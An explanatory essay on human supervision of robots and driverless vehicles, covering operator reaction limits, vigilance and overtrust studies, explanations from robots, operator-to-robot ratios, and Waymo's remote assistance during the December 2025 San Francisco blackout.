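Regulators often treat a person as the last safeguard, and EU rules will require that people be able to override and stop a high-risk machine. To intervene, an operator has to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act in time.

Suppose an operator is watching the coffee robot by video when it turns and heads for the armchair, five metres away, at one metre per second. The picture takes a quarter of a second to arrive. The operator takes 1.5 seconds to notice the turn, another 1.5 to see that the mug will pass close to the reader's head, and one second to decide what to do. Pressing the stop button and transmitting the command take another half second. By then the robot has travelled 4.75 metres. If it brakes as hard as Or's warehouse robot, it needs another 31 centimetres to stop, so it travels 5.06 metres in total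 and stops with the mug next to the reader's head.

The chance of failure also grows with each step. An operator who completes each of the four steps 95% of the time will prevent only 81% (0.95⁴) of the incidents.

### Attention when nothing goes wrong

When a robot is reliable, the operator's ability to notice problems suffers more than any other step of supervision. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (Mackworth, 1948), people watched a pointer move round a dial in small, regular steps and had to report when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter in the second.

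Supervising automation is harder because the operator usually has other work and has learned that the machine is normally right. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people steer and manage fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges and caught nearly all the failures.

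If the coffee robot's operator notices only a third of its mistakes and completes each of the other steps 95% of the time, the operator prevents about 28% of incidents. Noticing mistakes gets harder as the robot improves, because they become rarer. A robot that makes one serious mistake in 1,000 one-minute deliveries makes one about every 17 hours of operation. In the 2018 Uber self-driving crash, the operator was looking at a phone. A monitor that raises an alarm can help, but only if most of its alarms are real.

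Most companies that run driverless vehicles no longer have people watch them. In February 2026, US senator Edward Markey asked seven developers about their remote staff, and Aurora (2026) and the other six replied by letter. Waymo wrote that its remote agents do not monitor the cars. When a car meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request, and an agent answers it and then returns to a shared pool to wait for the next one. Tesla's operators likewise work through a queue of requests.

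This largely avoids the loss of attention, since each request gives the agent a specific task. But the agent now depends on the car to notice problems. The car can request help when it is uncertain, but it will not send a request about a danger it has failed to detect, which Or calls a silent failure.

Agents still get tired. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its agents a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Aurora's trucks run day and night, and its specialists work 12-hour shifts with breaks away from their desks.

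### Higher trust and better decisions

Once operators have noticed a problem, explanations might help them understand it and decide what to do. The aim is appropriate reliance: trusting the robot when it is right and stepping in when it is wrong. In *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, a survey of ways to influence trust in machines, Israelsen and Ahmed (2018) distinguish two ways of missing this aim: misuse, which is relying on a machine too much, and disuse, which is relying on it too little, for example by switching it off early.

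They argue that researchers should measure what people do with a machine as well as how much they say they trust it, since the two can differ. In an experiment they cite by Dzindolet and colleagues, feedback about a system's performance tended to raise the trust people reported, but their behaviour did not change accordingly.

*Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports a more alarming gap with a real robot. The robot guided 26 people to a room, making obvious navigation errors on the way for half of them. The researchers then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 people followed the robot, including those who had just seen its errors.

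*Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) reports the best-known experiments on explanations from robots. In an online simulation, a robot scouted buildings for danger, and the participant then decided whether to put on protective gear, which took time, before going in. Some participants received only the robot's verdict, while others also received an explanation, such as the robot's confidence or what its sensors had detected. Explanations improved people's understanding of the robot, their trust in it and the team's performance.

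This is encouraging because the researchers measured decisions as well as trust. The explanations also gave participants information they could use. A robot that reports 60% confidence gives its teammate a reason to put on the gear, whereas a fluent account of why the building is safe might discourage the teammate from doing so. The simulated robot's explanations came directly from its calculations, so they were faithful in a way that text from a large robot model often is not.

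In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation to the model's answer made participants more likely to rely on that answer, whether it was right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contradicted itself. The study didn't involve a robot, but an operator reading a robot's stated reasons has to make a similar decision about whether to rely on the robot.

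An explanation that makes an operator rely more on a robot, whether the robot is right or wrong, can still improve the average result. Suppose the robot proposes 1,000 actions, of which 900 are right, and an explanation raises the share that the operator accepts from 70% to 85% for right and wrong actions alike.

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right actions accepted | 630 | 765 |
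| Wrong actions rejected | 30 | 15 |
| Correct decisions in total | 660 | 780 |
| Wrong actions accepted | 70 | 85 |

With the explanation, the operator makes 120 more correct decisions but also lets 15 more wrong actions through. If rejecting a good action wastes a few seconds and accepting a bad one scalds somebody, the explanation has made supervision worse. Reporting only overall accuracy or average trust would hide this.

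Explanations can reduce reliance on an AI's wrong answers if they make checking easier. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this with 731 people in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Participants had to find the right exit from a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, explanations made little difference, since people could solve the maze themselves. In hard mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the explanation was quick to check.

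The operator can check the coffee robot's planned path at a glance if it is drawn on the camera image with the smallest gap to a person marked as "10 cm", whereas a message such as "I have chosen a safe route" contains nothing the operator can check.

Faulty explanations can reduce people's trust in a robot even when it behaves well. In *What Did My Car Say?* (2024), Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues showed 232 people simulated drives in which the car's explanations were sometimes wrong. Although the driving was identical, participants rated the car's driving ability lower and felt less comfortable relying on it when the explanations contained errors. These were ratings, so the study does not show whether people would have taken over at the right moments. A supervisor who loses confidence in a good controller because its text generator is poor may start to intervene unnecessarily.

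### What people ask a robot

People have many questions for robots besides "why did you do that?", the question most research on explanation addresses. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025) collected 1,893 questions from 100 people recruited online for *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* Each participant watched four or five short videos of robots doing housework and read two written reports of a robot's day, some of which included a mishap such as a broken plate. They wrote down what they would want to ask and rated how important it was that a robot could answer them.

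The researchers sorted the questions into 12 categories. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed on 79% of them.

| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the task | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you do that faster? |
| Assessment of its own work | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you bump into the bed? |
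| State of the surroundings | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
| How it knew something | 6.4% | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? |
| Beliefs, feelings and opinions | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
| Potential problems | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| How it decided | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? |
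| Future actions | 4.3% | Will you dry the dishes after washing them? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | Do you need to be charged? |

Participants rarely asked about potential problems, but they rated those questions the most important. Why-questions had the second-lowest average importance rating. Novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while people who knew more about robots asked more about difficult situations and how the robot made decisions.

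These people watched clips averaging 35 seconds. They were not supervising a robot or responsible for the result, and only a third said they had ever interacted with one. An operator with four seconds to act would have no time to ask most of these questions. The answers would be more useful beforehand, when the operator is learning which situations to watch for, or afterwards, when they are deciding whether to let the robot try again.

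A robot needs good records to answer many of the questions people ask it. A language model can make up a plausible cooking temperature, but reporting the actual one requires a log. Wachowiak and colleagues therefore suggest using the questions to decide what a robot should record. A log alone is not enough to answer a question about a potential problem, because the problem has not happened.

### A robot that reports its own limits

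One method for answering such questions is assumption-alignment tracking, which Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, use to explain how likely a robot is to succeed. Every control program relies on assumptions, such as that the gripper can reach the object or that the camera's view is clear. The method checks these assumptions during the task and estimates the chance of success from the results:

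1. Engineers list the assumptions that the robot's decision-making programs rely on.
2. For each assumption, they write a checker, a small function that takes the sensor readings and returns a score for how well the assumption holds. With m assumptions, the scores at time t form a list v(t) = [v₁(t), …, vₘ(t)].
3. They run the robot many times and record the scores and whether each run succeeded.
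4. They train a model on these records to estimate P(success | v), the probability of success given the scores.
5. During a new run, the program reports which assumptions are violated and the current probability of success. It then changes the score of a violated assumption, recalculates the probability and reports the difference.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a simulated robot that had to arrange nine coloured blocks on a table. It could move blocks into the central area, flip them, separate them or put them in their final positions. They recorded 66 runs, trained the model on 47 and tested it on the other 19. The model separated successes from failures well, scoring 0.916 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Its predicted probabilities were off by 8.6 percentage points on average. Both figures are uncertain because there were so few test runs.

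Early in one run, the robot's estimated chance of success was about 5%. The explanation listed five violated assumptions and gave the chance as 75% if one of them, "setup grippable", had been met. A few steps later, the estimate rose to about 75%, and according to the explanation it would have been 90% if "scatter reachable" had also been met. An explanation like this could help an operator decide whether to intervene and what to fix first, which a bare warning would not.

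The prediction that came true is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same model made both estimates. The model has also learned only which scores correlate with success. If blocks that are hard to grip also tend to lie out of reach, changing the "grippable" score in the calculation doesn't show what would happen if somebody moved the blocks closer together. The output can also be confusing. Cao and colleagues attribute the rise to "setup grippable" becoming satisfied, but their second printed explanation still lists it as violated.

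The researchers judged the explanations themselves and left user testing for future work. They acknowledged that they understood labels such as "hasPossession" because they had written them, and that other people would need plain sentences.

Applied to the coffee robot, the method could report that the chance of success is 40% because the room is too dark, and that it would be 95% with the light on. This answers the kind of question that people in the dataset rated most important. But the estimate covers only what the engineers count as success. If success means a full mug on the desk, the robot will report 95% even while it carries the mug past the reader's ear. For the robot to warn the operator about that, the engineers would have to count a close pass as a failure when they train the model. They would also have to think of the relevant assumption and list it, because the method has no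 checker for an unlisted assumption.

### How many robots can one person handle?

If a robot can run unattended and report when it needs help, one person can look after several. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, one of the developers of assumption-alignment tracking, introduced the classic estimate in the early 2000s under the name "fan-out":

N = 1 + NT/IT.

Neglect time (NT) is how long a robot runs acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT) is how long each intervention takes. If a coffee robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help, the operator has time to help nine others while it runs. One operator can therefore supervise N = 1 + NT/IT = 1 + 9/1 = 10 robots.

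This works perfectly only if the robots take turns needing help. Real requests arrive at irregular times, so sometimes no robot needs help and sometimes three need it at once. If the running times and help times keep the same averages but vary randomly, following exponential distributions, queueing theory gives the following results.

| Robots per operator | Share of time the operator is busy | Average wait before help begins |
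|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48% | 31 seconds |
| 10 | 83% | 2 minutes |
| 15 | 98% | 5.3 minutes |

With ten robots, an average of 2.5 are standing still at any moment, either waiting or being helped. Even when the operator is idle half the time, a robot that needs help waits half a minute on average. That is fine for a robot stopped at a closed door, but not for one holding a pan over a flame. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added waiting time to the estimate, including the time a vehicle waits because its operator has not yet noticed that it needs help.

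Operators can reduce these delays by sharing a pool of requests, so that whoever is free can help when others are busy. Sharing doesn't help much when a single cause affects all the robots. If a power cut stops all ten coffee robots at once, the last one waits nine minutes for a lone operator. In the formula, such an event lowers NT for every robot at the same time. Suppose a driverless car normally needs 30 seconds of help every 20 minutes, so one agent can handle 41 cars. If every dark traffic light triggers a request and each car reaches one every two minutes, the agent can handle only five.

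### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent first. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But many requests came at once, and cars waited in the road for answers.

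SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, the county transport authority's summary of a March 2026 public hearing, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during San Francisco's December power outage. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes the company's data as nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, so some cars may have stopped more than once. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 vehicles by hand. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation.

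The staff shortage also affected people trying to report the problem. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times, and that one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software, because the company could not help so many cars at once. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. An observer writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society also noted that some robotaxis were blocking others. Agents who treat each request separately may help the car at the back of a jam first, when only the one at the front can move.

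Waymo has since given its cars information about power cuts so they send fewer requests, which in effect restores the neglect time. It also has a new system for deciding which problems to handle first. At the hearing, its representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but gave no numbers. Zoox, a rival owned by Amazon, wrote to Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and reduces the number of available robotaxis if necessary. This keeps N within the staff's capacity when demand builds gradually, but in a sudden blackout the cars are already on the road.

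A California law requires companies, from July 2026, to staff a phone line on which emergency workers can reach a human within 30 seconds, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). The rule would have spared the dispatcher a 53-minute wait, but it does not limit how long a car may wait for an agent.

### What companies disclose about remote assistance

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies to have published both its fleet size and its number of agents. Waymo (2026) reported that in February it had about 70 agents on duty at any time and 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. Each agent covers fewer vehicles than that on the road, because some are parked or charging. The figures may also be out of date, since the service had spread to 15 US cities by August, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

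Human Progress, a website, argues that the ratio proves the cars handle the vast majority of situations on their own. By contrast, it says, Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles before loosening the rule. The ratio does support the website's claim for ordinary days, because 70 people could not steer 3,000 cars. But it is an average, and the blackout showed that it is a poor guide to the worst hours.

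How often the cars need help would be a better test. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey on the companies' replies, states that all seven refused to disclose this. Without this figure, nobody outside the companies can calculate the neglect time. Waymo did write that its cars resolve most requests themselves before an agent answers, and that an answer takes seconds on average.

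The companies gave more detail about where their staff work and how long a signal takes to travel.

| Company | Location of remote staff | One-way signal delay | Can staff drive the vehicle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed | No |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | No |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
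| Tesla | Texas, California | Not disclosed | As a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms in the US, 250 ms abroad | No, but they can prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph |
| Zoox | United States | At worst 333 ms | No |

Markey's office treats the differences in delay as a safety risk and notes that no federal standard sets a limit. For most of these companies, the delay matters less than the report suggests, because another quarter of a second makes little difference to an agent who needs several seconds to study a scene, and the car continues to brake and steer itself. Delay matters more when the operator drives the car directly. At 10 miles per hour, a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds. Tesla has not disclosed its delay.

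The companies also say that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, casts doubt on this. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes how, on 12 January, an empty Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children. The car stopped, as the law requires, and sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", although the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then drove past. Nobody was hurt, and five human drivers also passed the bus illegally.

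Here the car had noticed the situation and behaved correctly, and the human's wrong answer made things worse. The agent was in Michigan, so Markey's objection to staff in the Philippines does not apply. Investigators have not yet explained why the agent answered wrongly. A general remedy would be to guard more against a wrong "no", which puts children at risk, than against a wrong "yes", which only makes the car wait unnecessarily. The car could require a second agent to agree before it passes anything that might be a school bus, though this would increase the number of requests per car.

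Remote staff can also do things a car can't. After a Waymo car hit a student, who reported minor injuries, an agent called emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

US Senator Markey asked federal safety officials to investigate remote assistance for autonomous vehicles (Axios, *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, 2026). He also planned a bill covering the location and qualifications of remote staff, signal delays and reporting. In July 2026, after Independence Day traffic jams added to San Francisco's complaints about robotaxis, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) described proposed federal standards to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

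Markey asked only about road vehicles, but makers of household robots also use remote staff. When the company 1X opened orders for its humanoid NEO in October 2025, it offered a mode in which an employee steers the robot through chores it cannot yet do. Each such chore takes the employee's full attention, so the fan-out during it is one.

As these robots need less help, their makers will be able to assign more of them to each operator, which will make the fleet more vulnerable to a fault that affects many robots at once. If a software update leaves 1,000 household robots needing help on the same morning, and 20 operators spend three minutes on each, the last robot will wait about two and a half hours. A robot can safely wait that long if it can put down what it is holding and switch off the stove before it requests help.
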